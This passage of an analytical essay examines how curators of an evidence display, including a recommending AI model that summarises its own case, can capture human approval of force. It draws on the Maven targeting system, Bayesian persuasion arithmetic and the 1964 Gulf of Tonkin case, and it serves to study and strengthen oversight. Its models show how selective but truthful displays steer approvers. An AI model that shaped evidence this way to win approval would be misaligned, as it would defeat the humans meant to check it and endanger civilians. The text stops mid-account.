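# How control of the evidence display can capture human approval of force

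## What an approver of force sees, and who decides it

Many laws and military doctrines require a person to consent before the state uses force. A magistrate signs a warrant before the police enter a house, and a commander authorises an air strike before a pilot releases a weapon. Software now does much of the work of finding the house or the target, and legislators have often responded by keeping a person between the software's proposal and the act. Lawyers call this person a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the phrase as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some human oversight or involvement.

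The *approver*, the person whose consent the rule requires, seldom sees the house or the target. He or she sees an *evidence display*, which is everything that reaches the approver about a request: the screen or file, the briefing, the ranking, the options and the default. The *curator* is the person or system that selected, summarised or drew this material. The *approval loop* is the whole path from the collected data, through a recommendation and a display, to the decision and the order it releases. *Capture* occurs when the curator's choices, rather than the facts, determine what the approver decides, which can happen even if the approver keeps the right to refuse.

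Rule-makers tend to overlook this because they think about the person and the machine separately. Crootof and her co-authors describe a trap in which policymakers notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a human to make up for it, and neglect the new problems the combination creates. They also distinguish nine jobs a person in the loop might have, including correcting errors, being accountable and adding friction. The choice of job matters for force because, while an approver who is there to carry the blame only has to sign, one who is there to stop a wrongful raid has to know what is in the house.

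### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is one working loop of this kind, and a fair amount about it is now public. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a targeting and intelligence platform that the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has since risen significantly.

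The 179 comes from the reporter Katrina Manson, whose book on the programme appeared in 2026. She is also the source of the best-known figure for throughput. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives her estimate that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. CSIS quotes an anonymous official in her book who said language models made targeting five times faster. The two statements agree, but both come through Manson, so they don't independently confirm each other, and "process" could mean anything from a first detection to a finished file. Terrill reports that defence officials claim to have used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*,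 that the pace of the opening day did not have to be the result of AI.

The published accounts contain no evidence that anyone has deliberately used Maven to steer a commander. Maven is a useful case because one piece of software now handles so much of the process from sensor to order.

### Four kinds of curator

A *ruler* is anyone who commands the approver or the agencies that supply information to the approval process, from a head of government down to the approver's own superior. Rulers rarely handle files themselves, but they decide what the agencies look for, who serves as approver, and how quickly requests must be processed.

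An *insider* is an analyst, clerk or administrator with access to the material. Insiders can reach less of the loop than a ruler can, but they can alter a single case without anyone telling them to.

The *vendor* writes the software and sets its thresholds and defaults, which then apply to every case at once.

The last kind is the *recommending system* itself. When a model proposes a target and also summarizes the evidence for it, the model selects the evidence that the approver uses to judge its proposal.

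Several curators usually work on the same display. In Maven, government staff validate labels, Palantir builds the interface, and Anthropic's model Claude has supplied the language functions. CSIS reports that the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over contract terms and that rival companies have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. Switching suppliers would replace one of the curators without changing the wording of the rule that requires a commander's approval.

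### One request, from sensor to order

Suppose that a system proposes a raid on a farmhouse, which it has marked as a weapons store.

**Collection.** Drones, intercepts, informants and official registers supply the raw data. The approver cannot see a fact that nobody collected. If the drone watches the farmhouse only at night, there is no footage of children leaving for school in the morning. The ruler has the most influence here, because the ruler assigns the drones. An insider can get a similar effect by not updating an old register entry.

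**Selection.** Software or an analyst then picks out what deserves attention. According to CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models find potential targets in live video and draw a yellow box around them on the user's screen. Anything unboxed is still visible, but a busy viewer has little reason to look at it. A box can also lead to a strike that would not otherwise have happened. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven flagged a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Vendors set the sensitivity of such detectors, and an insider can delete a detection or add one by hand.

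Fusion software joins the separate feeds into one picture, which saves time. CSIS cites an estimate by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that work once spread across eight or nine systems now happens in one. But an analyst who had to go from terminal to terminal could also notice when two of them disagreed. Fusion software settles many such disagreements before anyone sees them. Matching rules that the vendor wrote combine a phone signal near the farmhouse on Tuesday and a lorry on Friday into a single pattern. The next stage then treats a doubtful match as fact. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related point in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, that these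 algorithms form a chain in which each one passes its flaws to the next.

**Summary.** No approver can read the underlying file. Officials told Terrill's outlet that Maven handles about 6 million pages of text a day. So a staff officer or a language model condenses the file on the farmhouse into a paragraph, which may omit an informant's report that the owner sold up in the spring. The writer can also include the report but leave out the reason to believe the informant. Under older arrangements, an intelligence staff would have read the material before the operators did. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's effort went into getting around that separation and delivering AI straight to operations, which removes readers who might have restored the missing caveat.

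The system ranks the requests and the options within each request. Maven's algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike, and public demonstrations compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Those criteria help to choose a means of attack, not to decide whether to attack. CSIS notes that the platform is also meant to show the location of civilians in the same interface, so that information may be available to the approver but not used in the ranking. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, which is about careers and public services rather than war, that authority operates through the formation of the set of options, before any final decision. If the approver can compare three ways of raiding the farmhouse but has no button for another week of surveillance, the curator has already decided the main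 question, which is whether to raid it at all.

**Rendering** turns the ranked file into a screen with colours, icons, open and closed tabs, and a highlighted button. Two screens with the same facts can lead to different decisions if one shows the school run on the front page and the other puts it behind a tab. The vendor makes most of these display choices. An insider with access to the display software could also make the screen differ from the file.

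**The click** is when the approver consents or refuses. The evidence is fixed by now, but a ruler can still set the time allowed, what happens when it runs out, and what consequences the approver faces for refusing. The ruler can also send a refused request to a different approver on the next shift. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) relays a report in *The New Yorker* that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. That is a short path, but the number of clicks doesn't measure how long anyone thought between them.

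The order issued after approval may be broader than the request the approver saw. For example, the approver may agree to a daylight search of a farmhouse, but the order also covers neighbouring buildings or permits entry at night. An insider or a faulty template can cause this. Maven users order a strike and watch its effects on the same platform, so the approver may also learn the outcome from the same display they relied on to approve the strike. Earlier errors then have a good chance of staying hidden from the one person whose job was to catch them.

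### Formal and effective veto

A *formal veto* is the right to refuse, while an *effective veto* is the ability to refuse when the facts call for it. The farmhouse panel or commander keeps the formal veto at every stage above, but loses the effective veto as soon as the display no longer shows the facts that would justify a refusal.

The US military's public position concerns the formal veto. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the war effort against Iran, said in a March 2026 video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to the defence news site DefenseScoop. A Pentagon official similarly told Bloomberg that "commanders remain in charge of every decision", in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both statements may well be accurate, but neither covers what information the commander sees when deciding.

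Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets with little visibility into why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, told through a reporter, so it cannot show how common the habit is. Accepting a candidate target is also an earlier step than ordering a strike, but that may make the problem worse, because the commander who later considers the strike receives a target that a person has already validated and may count that as a check.

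Critics made this point in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* inquiry. A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had by then turned AI targeting into a political issue. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warned against blaming the software for everything. If commanders have decided how much civilian harm they will accept, he said, the machine operates within a framework that people set,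 and AI can also help to verify intelligence. His caution fits the list of curators above, since a ruler who sets the rules can determine the outcome even if the machine is perfectly accurate.

A British parliamentary committee had reached much the same view two days earlier, in a report on automated decisions generally. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement, and its demand that the reviewer be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view.

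How much human judgment can survive a machine recommendation is disputed. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Rosa Villar argues that a system which hands over ready-made target profiles strips out the context that gives the data meaning, reducing authorisation to a "nominal input". She accepts that a tool which only presents the gathered information leaves human judgment intact. Her argument seems right about a profile that arrives without its supporting evidence, but too strong as a claim about every system that produces profiles. Maven users can switch between types of sensor without leaving the platform, so the footage behind a yellow box may be easy to reach. A targeter may not open it for the four-hundredth box of the day, but a designer can measure whether they do.

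According to Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One*, a lawyers' commentary, a policy that promises human review by itself only describes a control. To find out whether the control operates, one has to ask who reviews the output, what that person sees, how much time they have, and whether rejecting the output carries a penalty.

Current proposals in Congress differ on whether approvers must check what they are shown against another source. In June 2026 a Senate committee adopted an amendment that would write into law the Pentagon's 2023 directive on human judgment in autonomous weapons, which mostly protects the formal veto. A House bill of July 2026 would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would be a *verification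 channel*, a route to the facts or to a check on the display, provided that the curator does not also control the other source. By contrast, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. People would then have to stop an action already under way, instead of only having to withhold consent.

### Capture, automation bias and haste

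The targeter who clicked "accept" may have done so because of *automation bias*, a person's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which can occur without anyone manipulating them. Hehir (2026), in the campaigner's article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, traces this bias to the false belief that software surpasses human abilities. Ji cites research that finds over-reliance even where a person keeps formal authority. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) rightly distinguishes deliberately shortening the time for checking targets from the way automation bias erodes judgment.

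Haste, automation bias and capture produce similar records, with long runs of approvals and few questions, but a different change reveals each one. If the approver of the farmhouse raid makes a better decision when given an extra day with the same display, haste was at fault. If the approver starts looking for holes in the recommendation when it is attributed to a junior analyst, with the display and the time unchanged, the earlier trust was automation bias. If the decision flips when somebody else chooses what goes into the display, with the facts, the time and the source unchanged, it depended on the curator's selection, which is capture.

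Under this definition, capture does not require bad intent. A vendor who hides surveillance footage behind a tab to tidy the screen can determine decisions as thoroughly as an insider who deletes it. Intent matters once someone finds the pattern, because only a deliberate curator adapts in response. Accidental and deliberate curation are hardest to tell apart when the system that recommends force also selects the evidence. A model biased towards raids by its training data may produce the same pattern as one that selects evidence to win approval.

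In practice, haste, automation bias and incomplete evidence make one another worse. At 5,000 targets a day, a single approver working round the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Many people share the load, and most processed targets presumably never become strikes, but a ruler who wants approvers to ask fewer questions can achieve a lot by sending them more requests. Each problem still needs its own remedy. More staff cures haste, and training may reduce automation bias, but neither helps much if the file leaves out the school run, even when the approver is patient, sceptical and well trained.

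### A panel with 1,000 requests

In a simplified example, a three-person panel must approve every armed operation that a system proposes. Of the 1,000 requests it receives each year, 300 would meet the legal standard if the panel knew all the facts, and 700 would not. These figures are assumed for easy arithmetic and do not estimate the error rate of Maven or any other real system. Over 250 working days, the panel receives four requests a day and has two hours for each, so haste is not the main difficulty.

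A perfect panel approves the 300 and refuses the 700. A panel that approves everything lets through 700 unlawful operations, and anyone who looks at its record will suspect a rubber stamp. Consider instead a panel whose display carries no information about which requests are lawful, and which refuses 70 per cent of them more or less at random. On average it refuses 490 of the 700 unlawful requests and 210 of the 300 lawful ones. It therefore approves 300 operations in total, of which 210 are unlawful:

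| Panel | Approves, lawful | Approves, unlawful | Total approved | Total refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Approves everything | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refuses 70% at random | 90 | 210 | 300 | 700 |

The perfect panel and the random one have the same annual statistics, so a minister could cite 700 refusals in either case as proof of a working veto. The panels differ in how much more often they refuse unlawful requests than lawful ones. The perfect panel refuses every unlawful request and no lawful ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. The random panel refuses 70 per cent of each, and the panel that approves everything refuses none of either. The difference is zero for both, so neither has an effective veto.

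A curator with a purpose can do better than random. He can let the panel refuse several hundred requests he does not care about and arrange the display only for the few dozen he does care about. The panel's members would see themselves refusing most requests. They could not calculate the difference between the two rates, because they do not know which 300 requests are lawful and can judge only from the display.

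## Estimating how far a selective display can move a careful approver

A careful panel limits how far a curator can exploit its dependence on the display. Such a panel knows that about 300 of its 1,000 requests meet the legal standard and that the curator wants approvals, and it updates its beliefs correctly on whatever it sees. The estimate below excludes the effects of haste and automation bias.

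### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the limit on how far a prosecutor can sway a judge by choosing how to investigate. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and he does.

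If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation always settles the question, she convicts 30 per cent. He does best with an investigation that has two possible results. Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and so do three in seven of the innocent, while the other four in seven get "innocent". Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones now carry the result "guilty". The judge knows that this result is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent, and while knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. (The model breaks ties in his favour. If he let 29 innocent defendants through instead of 30, there would be no tie to break.)

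The judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits, because acquitting a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if she were any more confident of guilt, he could have gotten another innocent person convicted.

### The same arithmetic for the panel

The panel's *approval threshold*, t, is how probable it must be that a request meets the standard before the panel consents. The share of requests that meet the standard is p, which is 0.3 in the running example. For now, we assume that t is 0.5.

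The curator shapes the investigation by choosing what to collect. Suppose lorries visit every real weapons store at night, and also visit three in seven of the other buildings on the system's list, because farmers move their harvest then. The curator sends the drone to look only for lorries at night and reports each result truthfully. The panel sees "night lorries" on 300 lawful requests and 300 unlawful ones. It approves all 600, half of them wrongly.

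No honest display can get more than this out of a careful panel. Let A be the share of requests that the panel approves. The panel approves a group of requests that look alike only if at least a share t of them is lawful, so the lawful requests among its approvals come to at least t × A. But there are only p lawful requests altogether. Hence t × A ≤ p, which gives

A ≤ p/t.

When p is below t, the curator reaches this ceiling by putting every lawful request into the approved group and then adding unlawful ones until the lawful share has dropped to t. The wrongful approvals then come to p/t − p. If p is at or above t, the panel approves everything on its prior belief alone, so the curator does best by showing it nothing.

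Kamenica and Gentzkow derive the same figure from the judge's beliefs. A careful judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. In the courtroom example, her estimated probability of guilt ends up at zero in 40 per cent of cases and at 0.5 in 60 per cent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor loses no convictions in the cases at zero, because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

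For the panel's 1,000 requests, the ceiling falls as the threshold rises:

| Approval threshold | Approved | Unlawful among them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 333 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 303 | 3 |

At the ceiling, the unlawful share of approvals is 1 − t whatever the prior, which affects only the number of approvals. If 100 requests in 1,000 were lawful instead of 300, a threshold of 0.5 would allow 200 approvals, 100 of them wrong.

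Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore removes nine-tenths of the wrongful raids, without anyone having to discover what the curator left out. In the model this blocks no lawful operations, because the curator responds with a more discriminating display and still gets all 300 approved. In practice, a strict panel would probably refuse some lawful requests along with unlawful ones, because evidence about a farmhouse often can't support 90 per cent confidence however hard the curator tries.

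### What the panel gets for its trouble

With a threshold of 0.5, the panel correctly approves 300 requests and correctly refuses 400, so it is right in 70 per cent of cases. It would be right just as often if it refused every request unread, so reading the files does not improve its accuracy.

At a threshold of 0.9 the panel is right much more often, in 967 cases, but by its own standard it again does no better than if it had refused everything. A threshold reflects how an approver weighs the two possible mistakes. If a wrongful raid does harm a and a wrongful refusal does harm b, consent makes sense once the probability that the raid is lawful reaches a/(a + b). A threshold of 0.9 therefore means that the panel counts a wrongful raid as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Its 33⅓ wrongful raids then weigh as much as the 300 wrongful refusals that would result from refusing everything.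 The people in the farmhouses are still much better off than under the looser threshold, because they face 33 unlawful raids instead of 300.

The gap between the two refusal rates is less useful here than in the earlier example, where it exposed the random panel. A panel with a threshold of 0.5 refuses 57 per cent of unlawful requests and no lawful ones. Half of the operations this panel approves are unlawful, even though a gap of 57 percentage points looks like a working veto. Anyone judging the loop needs to know the unlawful share of approvals as well as the gap.

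The random panel made 420 mistakes in 1,000, which is worse than refusing everything. Selection alone cannot make a careful panel do that badly. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be involved. In an approval loop, a result that bad could also mean that the panel is wrong about how the curator selects.

The curator's best display also leaves a recognisable pattern, in which the refused requests are hopeless and the approved requests bunch just above the threshold. An honest display would normally produce some strong cases and some near misses.

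### Where the assumptions give way

Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests are lawful but the panel believes 400 are. The curator can then mix two-thirds of the unlawful requests in with the lawful ones before the panel's belief that a request in the mix is lawful drops to 0.5. He gets 767 approvals, 467 of them wrong. If the panel believes that half of all requests are lawful, it approves all 1,000 without any evidence. Whoever tells the panel the base rate therefore has much of the curator's power. In practice this may well be the curator, with a line such as "most of our nominations check out".

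The model assumes that the judge knows what the prosecutor tested for and that he cannot alter or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could do no better without this commitment, in any form of communication with the same judge, provided that she understands what he is doing. The ceiling of p/t therefore also holds for curators who are not bound to a method, but it fails when the panel is mistaken about the method. Suppose a software update makes the system flag any vehicle at night instead of lorries, and six in seven unlawful buildings now qualify. A panel that has not been told will approve 900 requests, 600 of them wrongly. Anyone counting the recommendations could detect the change, because they would rise from 600 to 900.

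Courts have tried to enforce the honest reporting that the model assumes. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that such a rule makes control over what evidence is gathered more important. For example, a duty to hand over drone footage doesn't help the approver if nobody flew the drone in the morning.

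The method assumes one curator and one approver. A second presenter with the opposite interest may show what the first left out, as discussed in the section on arguing against the recommendation. Adding approvers makes less difference if they all see the same display, since the curator can aim it at whichever member's consent he needs. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, he gets 600 approvals under majority rule and 333 under unanimity. If he can brief the members separately and each cares how the others vote, the method no longer gives a simple answer.

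### When silence counts as bad news

An older line of economics reaches the opposite conclusion about selective displays. It assumes that the curator already knows the facts and can withhold them, but that the panel can verify anything he states. Under these assumptions, all the facts come out. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) summarises this result, which goes back to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

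Suppose a commander sends officers in proportion to the strength of the evidence, rated from 1 to 10, and an analyst always wants as many officers as possible. An analyst whose file rates 10 will show it, because otherwise the commander would group it with weaker files. The commander can then infer that a silent analyst holds a 9 at best, so an analyst with a 9 shows it too. The same reasoning repeats for each lower rating until the commander takes silence to mean a 1. It also applies to the panel. If the only thing to learn about a request is whether it is lawful, the curator proves that the 300 lawful requests are lawful and the panel refuses the rest, so there are no wrongful raids.

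This depends on the commander responding by degrees. If a panel can only say yes or no, the sender gains nothing extra by distinguishing the strongest file from a middling one. Titova and Zhang prove that with two possible decisions and a rich enough range of facts, a sender who has made no commitment can do as well as the committed prosecutor. The sender sorts the requests into two groups and truthfully states only which group each one belongs to. "Lorries visit this building at night" is true and checkable for all 600 requests in one group. The panel knows that half of them are lawful, and approves them.

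A rich range of facts lets the curator draw the line exactly where he wants it. In the original courtroom example, the only fact is guilt or innocence, so nothing distinguishes the innocent defendants the prosecutor would release from those he wouldn't. He would have to release four in seven innocent defendants at random, and without a commitment he would be tempted to release none, so the 60 per cent conviction rate would collapse. Real farmhouses differ in many ways, so an approval loop is closer to the rich case.

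Titova and Zhang also note that full disclosure remains a possible outcome, in which the receiver assumes the worst whenever the sender withholds anything. Whether the curator gets 600 approvals or 300 can therefore depend on how the panel habitually reads a vague file. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver can force full disclosure by committing in advance to the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. For the panel, this would mean refusing every request whose file lacks an item on a published list. Such a rule is hard to keep because it will eventually require the panel to refuse a raid it believes is lawful.

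Even a sceptical panel can't always tell why evidence is missing. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists the known reasons why full disclosure fails. The sender may be able to prove only part of what he knows, as when a report rests on a secret informant. The receiver may not know what evidence the sender has. If drones never film half of the farms by day, a file without daytime footage could come from an honest analyst as easily as from a dishonest one. Disclosure may also take resources, such as the analyst hours needed to prepare it.

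Escudé then shows that a sender can disclose everything he knows and still steer the receiver. In his model the sender learns about the facts in secret and can prove at least some good news. He reveals everything he has learned, but he gains influence by choosing what not to learn. If every analyst had to share everything in the file, the curator could still select evidence at the collection stage, and the panel would receive a complete file that covered only night lorries.

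### Letting the panel check

Suppose a verification channel reveals the truth about half of all requests, chosen at random, before the panel decides. Of the 600 requests that the display favours, 300 are checked. The panel approves the 150 that are lawful and refuses the 150 that are unlawful. It approves the other 300 because the display favours them. Approvals fall from 600 to 450, wrongful approvals fall from 300 to 150, and the panel is right in 85 per cent of cases instead of 70.

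The curator cannot recover the loss by redesigning the display. Random checks remove the same share of doubtful requests from his control however he presents them, so his best display stays the same and wrongful approvals fall in proportion to the share checked. This assumes that he cannot predict or influence which requests are checked. The section on random samples covers how large a sample an auditor needs.

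Weak checks also have some value. The curator's display leaves the panel indifferent between approving and refusing every request it approves, so even a little extra information makes the panel better off, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note about the judge. A single phone call to the local school might change the decision.

The estimate gets more complicated if the approver decides when to check. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender for whom informative displays are costly, and receivers who can pay to learn the truth after seeing the display. Cheaper checking hurts the sender when a receiver who was about to accept learns that the case is bad. But when a receiver who was about to refuse learns that the case is good, the sender gains an acceptance without having paid for the evidence.

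Which effect wins depends on κ, the price of information to the sender. His cost is κ times the variance of the beliefs that the display produces, measured on a scale where 1 is the value to him of having every request approved. With a prior of 0.3, a κ of 2 means that a display settling every request would cost the curator as much as 420 approvals are worth to him. When every receiver has a threshold of one half, Lukyanov and Safaryan find the following:

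- If κ is below 2, cheaper checking never reduces disclosure. Once checking is cheap enough, the sender makes his favourable displays more convincing, so that fewer receivers bother to check them.
- If κ is exactly 2, disclosure stays the same, except in a limiting case where several displays are equally good for the sender.
- If κ is above 2, cheaper checking never increases disclosure. It strictly reduces it over the range where the sender still shows something but no longer rules out any case completely.

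Their formulas give the following results for the panel with κ at 2.5. If the burden of a check varies between zero and 0.77 of the harm of a wrong decision, the curator uses the familiar display, and the panel checks 390 requests and wrongly approves 105 others, all unlawful. If the highest burden falls to 0.5, the curator stops showing anything. The panel then checks 600 requests, finds and approves 180 lawful ones, and wrongly refuses the other 120 lawful requests. It makes more mistakes despite checking more often, but they are all refusals, and it approves no unlawful raids. Someone who worried only about wrongful raids would prefer the second arrangement, even though the panel, which weighs both kinds of mistake equally, is worse off.

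The dividing line at 2 disappears when approvers have different thresholds. In the family of cases that Lukyanov and Safaryan solve, the effect of easier checking depends on κ divided by a measure of how tightly the thresholds cluster. As long as the sender still discloses something, easier checking reduces disclosure if this ratio is between about 0.22 and 2.28, and increases it outside that range. I doubt a designer could measure κ this precisely. Where software has already assembled the evidence and can show it with almost no extra effort, κ is probably small, and the worry that easier checking will reduce disclosure mostly goes away. The worry is more serious where a fuller display requires more drone hours or more analysts. There, a rule that sets the minimum contents of a file would stop the curator from leaving the work to the panel's own checks.

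The risk of leaks is another check. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026, preliminary draft) describes a sender who fears that the receiver will learn more than he chose to show, and who judges each display by the worst result a leak could bring. If the whole truth might come out whatever he shows, he can do no better than to show it himself. The panel's curator would then get 300 approvals, none of them wrongful.

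### A report that is sometimes dictated

A respectable institution, such as an intelligence assessment office with a published method, may stand between the curator and the panel. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model an institution that can't always withstand pressure. A leader announces how the institution will prepare its report. With some probability, the institution is independent and follows the announced method. Otherwise, the leader learns the truth and dictates the report. The reader knows the probability but can't tell which has happened.

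In the panel's case, a dictated report always recommends the raid. The curator compensates by commissioning a stricter method for the genuine reports, so that the two kinds together still lead the panel to approve exactly 300 unlawful requests. This works as long as at least four in seven reports are genuine. At exactly four in seven, the official method has to be perfect, because dictated reports account for all 300 wrongful approvals. Below that share, a recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right, so the panel refuses every request and approvals fall abruptly from 600 to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust, and show that some combination of prior and credibility produces one whenever the leader and the reader are truly in conflict.

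A stricter panel loses trust much sooner. By the same arithmetic, a panel with a threshold of 0.9 needs 20 reports in 21 to be genuine. A ruler who wants a strict panel's consent therefore has reason to leave the assessment office mostly alone.

Sometimes the reader even benefits from a weaker institution. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state uses a central bank's report to attract investment from a firm, which can invest a lot, a little or nothing. When the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report and the firm earns an expected 1/4, the same as with no report. When the bank is independent only two times in three, the firm can believe good news only if the official report reveals everything, and its expected earnings rise to 1/3. The firm gains because it has a middle option. A panel that can only vote yes or no gets no such benefit, because the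 curator's unfavourable reports already leave it in no doubt.

These figures assume that the panel knows how often an insider dictates the report. Suppose it believes that every report is genuine, but an insider dictates one in five. The genuine reports let through 240 unlawful requests and the dictated ones 140, for a total of 380 wrongful approvals. A panel that overestimates how often reports are genuine loses the protection of the ceiling, just as it does when it misjudges the prior.

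### Control of the options

A curator who controls the options can sway an approver without hiding anything. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained in 1978 how this works in public spending, when an official proposes a budget and voters must either accept it or get a fixed alternative.

Suppose the panel knows all the facts about the farmhouse and wants force at level 3 on a scale where 0 is doing nothing and 6 is an armed assault at night. It dislikes each option in proportion to its distance from 3. The curator offers only level 6 or nothing. Both are three steps from 3, so the panel is indifferent and accepts 6. It would strictly prefer 5.9 to nothing. The curator can get approval for twice the level of force the panel wants, even though every statement on the screen is true and complete.

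Another option would help this panel, though better information would not. If the panel can also order a week of surveillance, which counts as level 1, it has an alternative only two steps from the level it prefers and will accept nothing above 5. If it can order a daylight search at level 2, the limit falls to 4. If it can amend the proposal, it gets 3. A panel that minds too much force twice as much as too little will refuse anything above 4.5, even when the only alternative is to do nothing.

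Removing options can also lower the approval threshold. Suppose that a wrongful raid does nine units of harm and that refusing a lawful one does one unit, because officers can keep watching the house. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If surveillance is no longer an option, a refusal means losing sight of the weapons. The harm of refusing a lawful raid might then rise to nine units, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. A curator who also selects the evidence could then obtain, from a panel whose values have not changed, 600 approvals instead of 333 and 300 wrongful raids instead of 33.

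Kitano and Yanagita describe a sender who controls both the receiver's options and the receiver's information, as Apple does when it decides which apps a developer may offer and which customer data the developer sees. If the sender fears leaks, he may prefer to offer fewer options, because a leaked fact can't lead the receiver to choose an option that has been removed. A designer who gives the panel a second source of facts should therefore check whether the list of options gets shorter.

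## Finding what people left out of the file

Real approvers seldom know how a curator selects the evidence, and the file doesn't show them that anything is missing. The clearest evidence of how omissions work comes from a few cases in which someone later obtained both the file and its source material.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox, which was collecting signals intelligence off the coast. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress soon passed a resolution that he used to expand the war in Vietnam.

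Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, concludes that the second attack never happened. He was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He used 122 intelligence reports, while the agency's official account had used fifteen. The 122 reports showed that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged in the first fight.

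About three hours before the shooting, Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, sent a warning, at the highest priority, of a possible naval operation against the American patrol. They had intercepted only the first part of a message, which told some boats to make ready for "military operations". The message named no target; the Marines supplied it themselves. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or a voyage. A navy listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling, gave it a much lower priority, and released it two hours after the firing had stopped. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, did not know that the Marines' warning was an interpretation and took it for an intercepted plan to attack his ships.

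The destroyers then manoeuvred and fired at radar contacts in the dark for about two hours. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews thought they had dodged over two dozen torpedoes. Navy pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no other vessel. Within an hour of the firing ending, Herrick radioed that the action left "many doubts" and suggested an air search for wreckage in the morning. He and his officers had realised that the sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers whenever the ships turned.

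The doubts of Herrick, the best-placed witness, did reach Washington through a working channel before the strike was launched. Johnson had approved the strike by then, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, to confirm before the aircraft left that the attack had happened.

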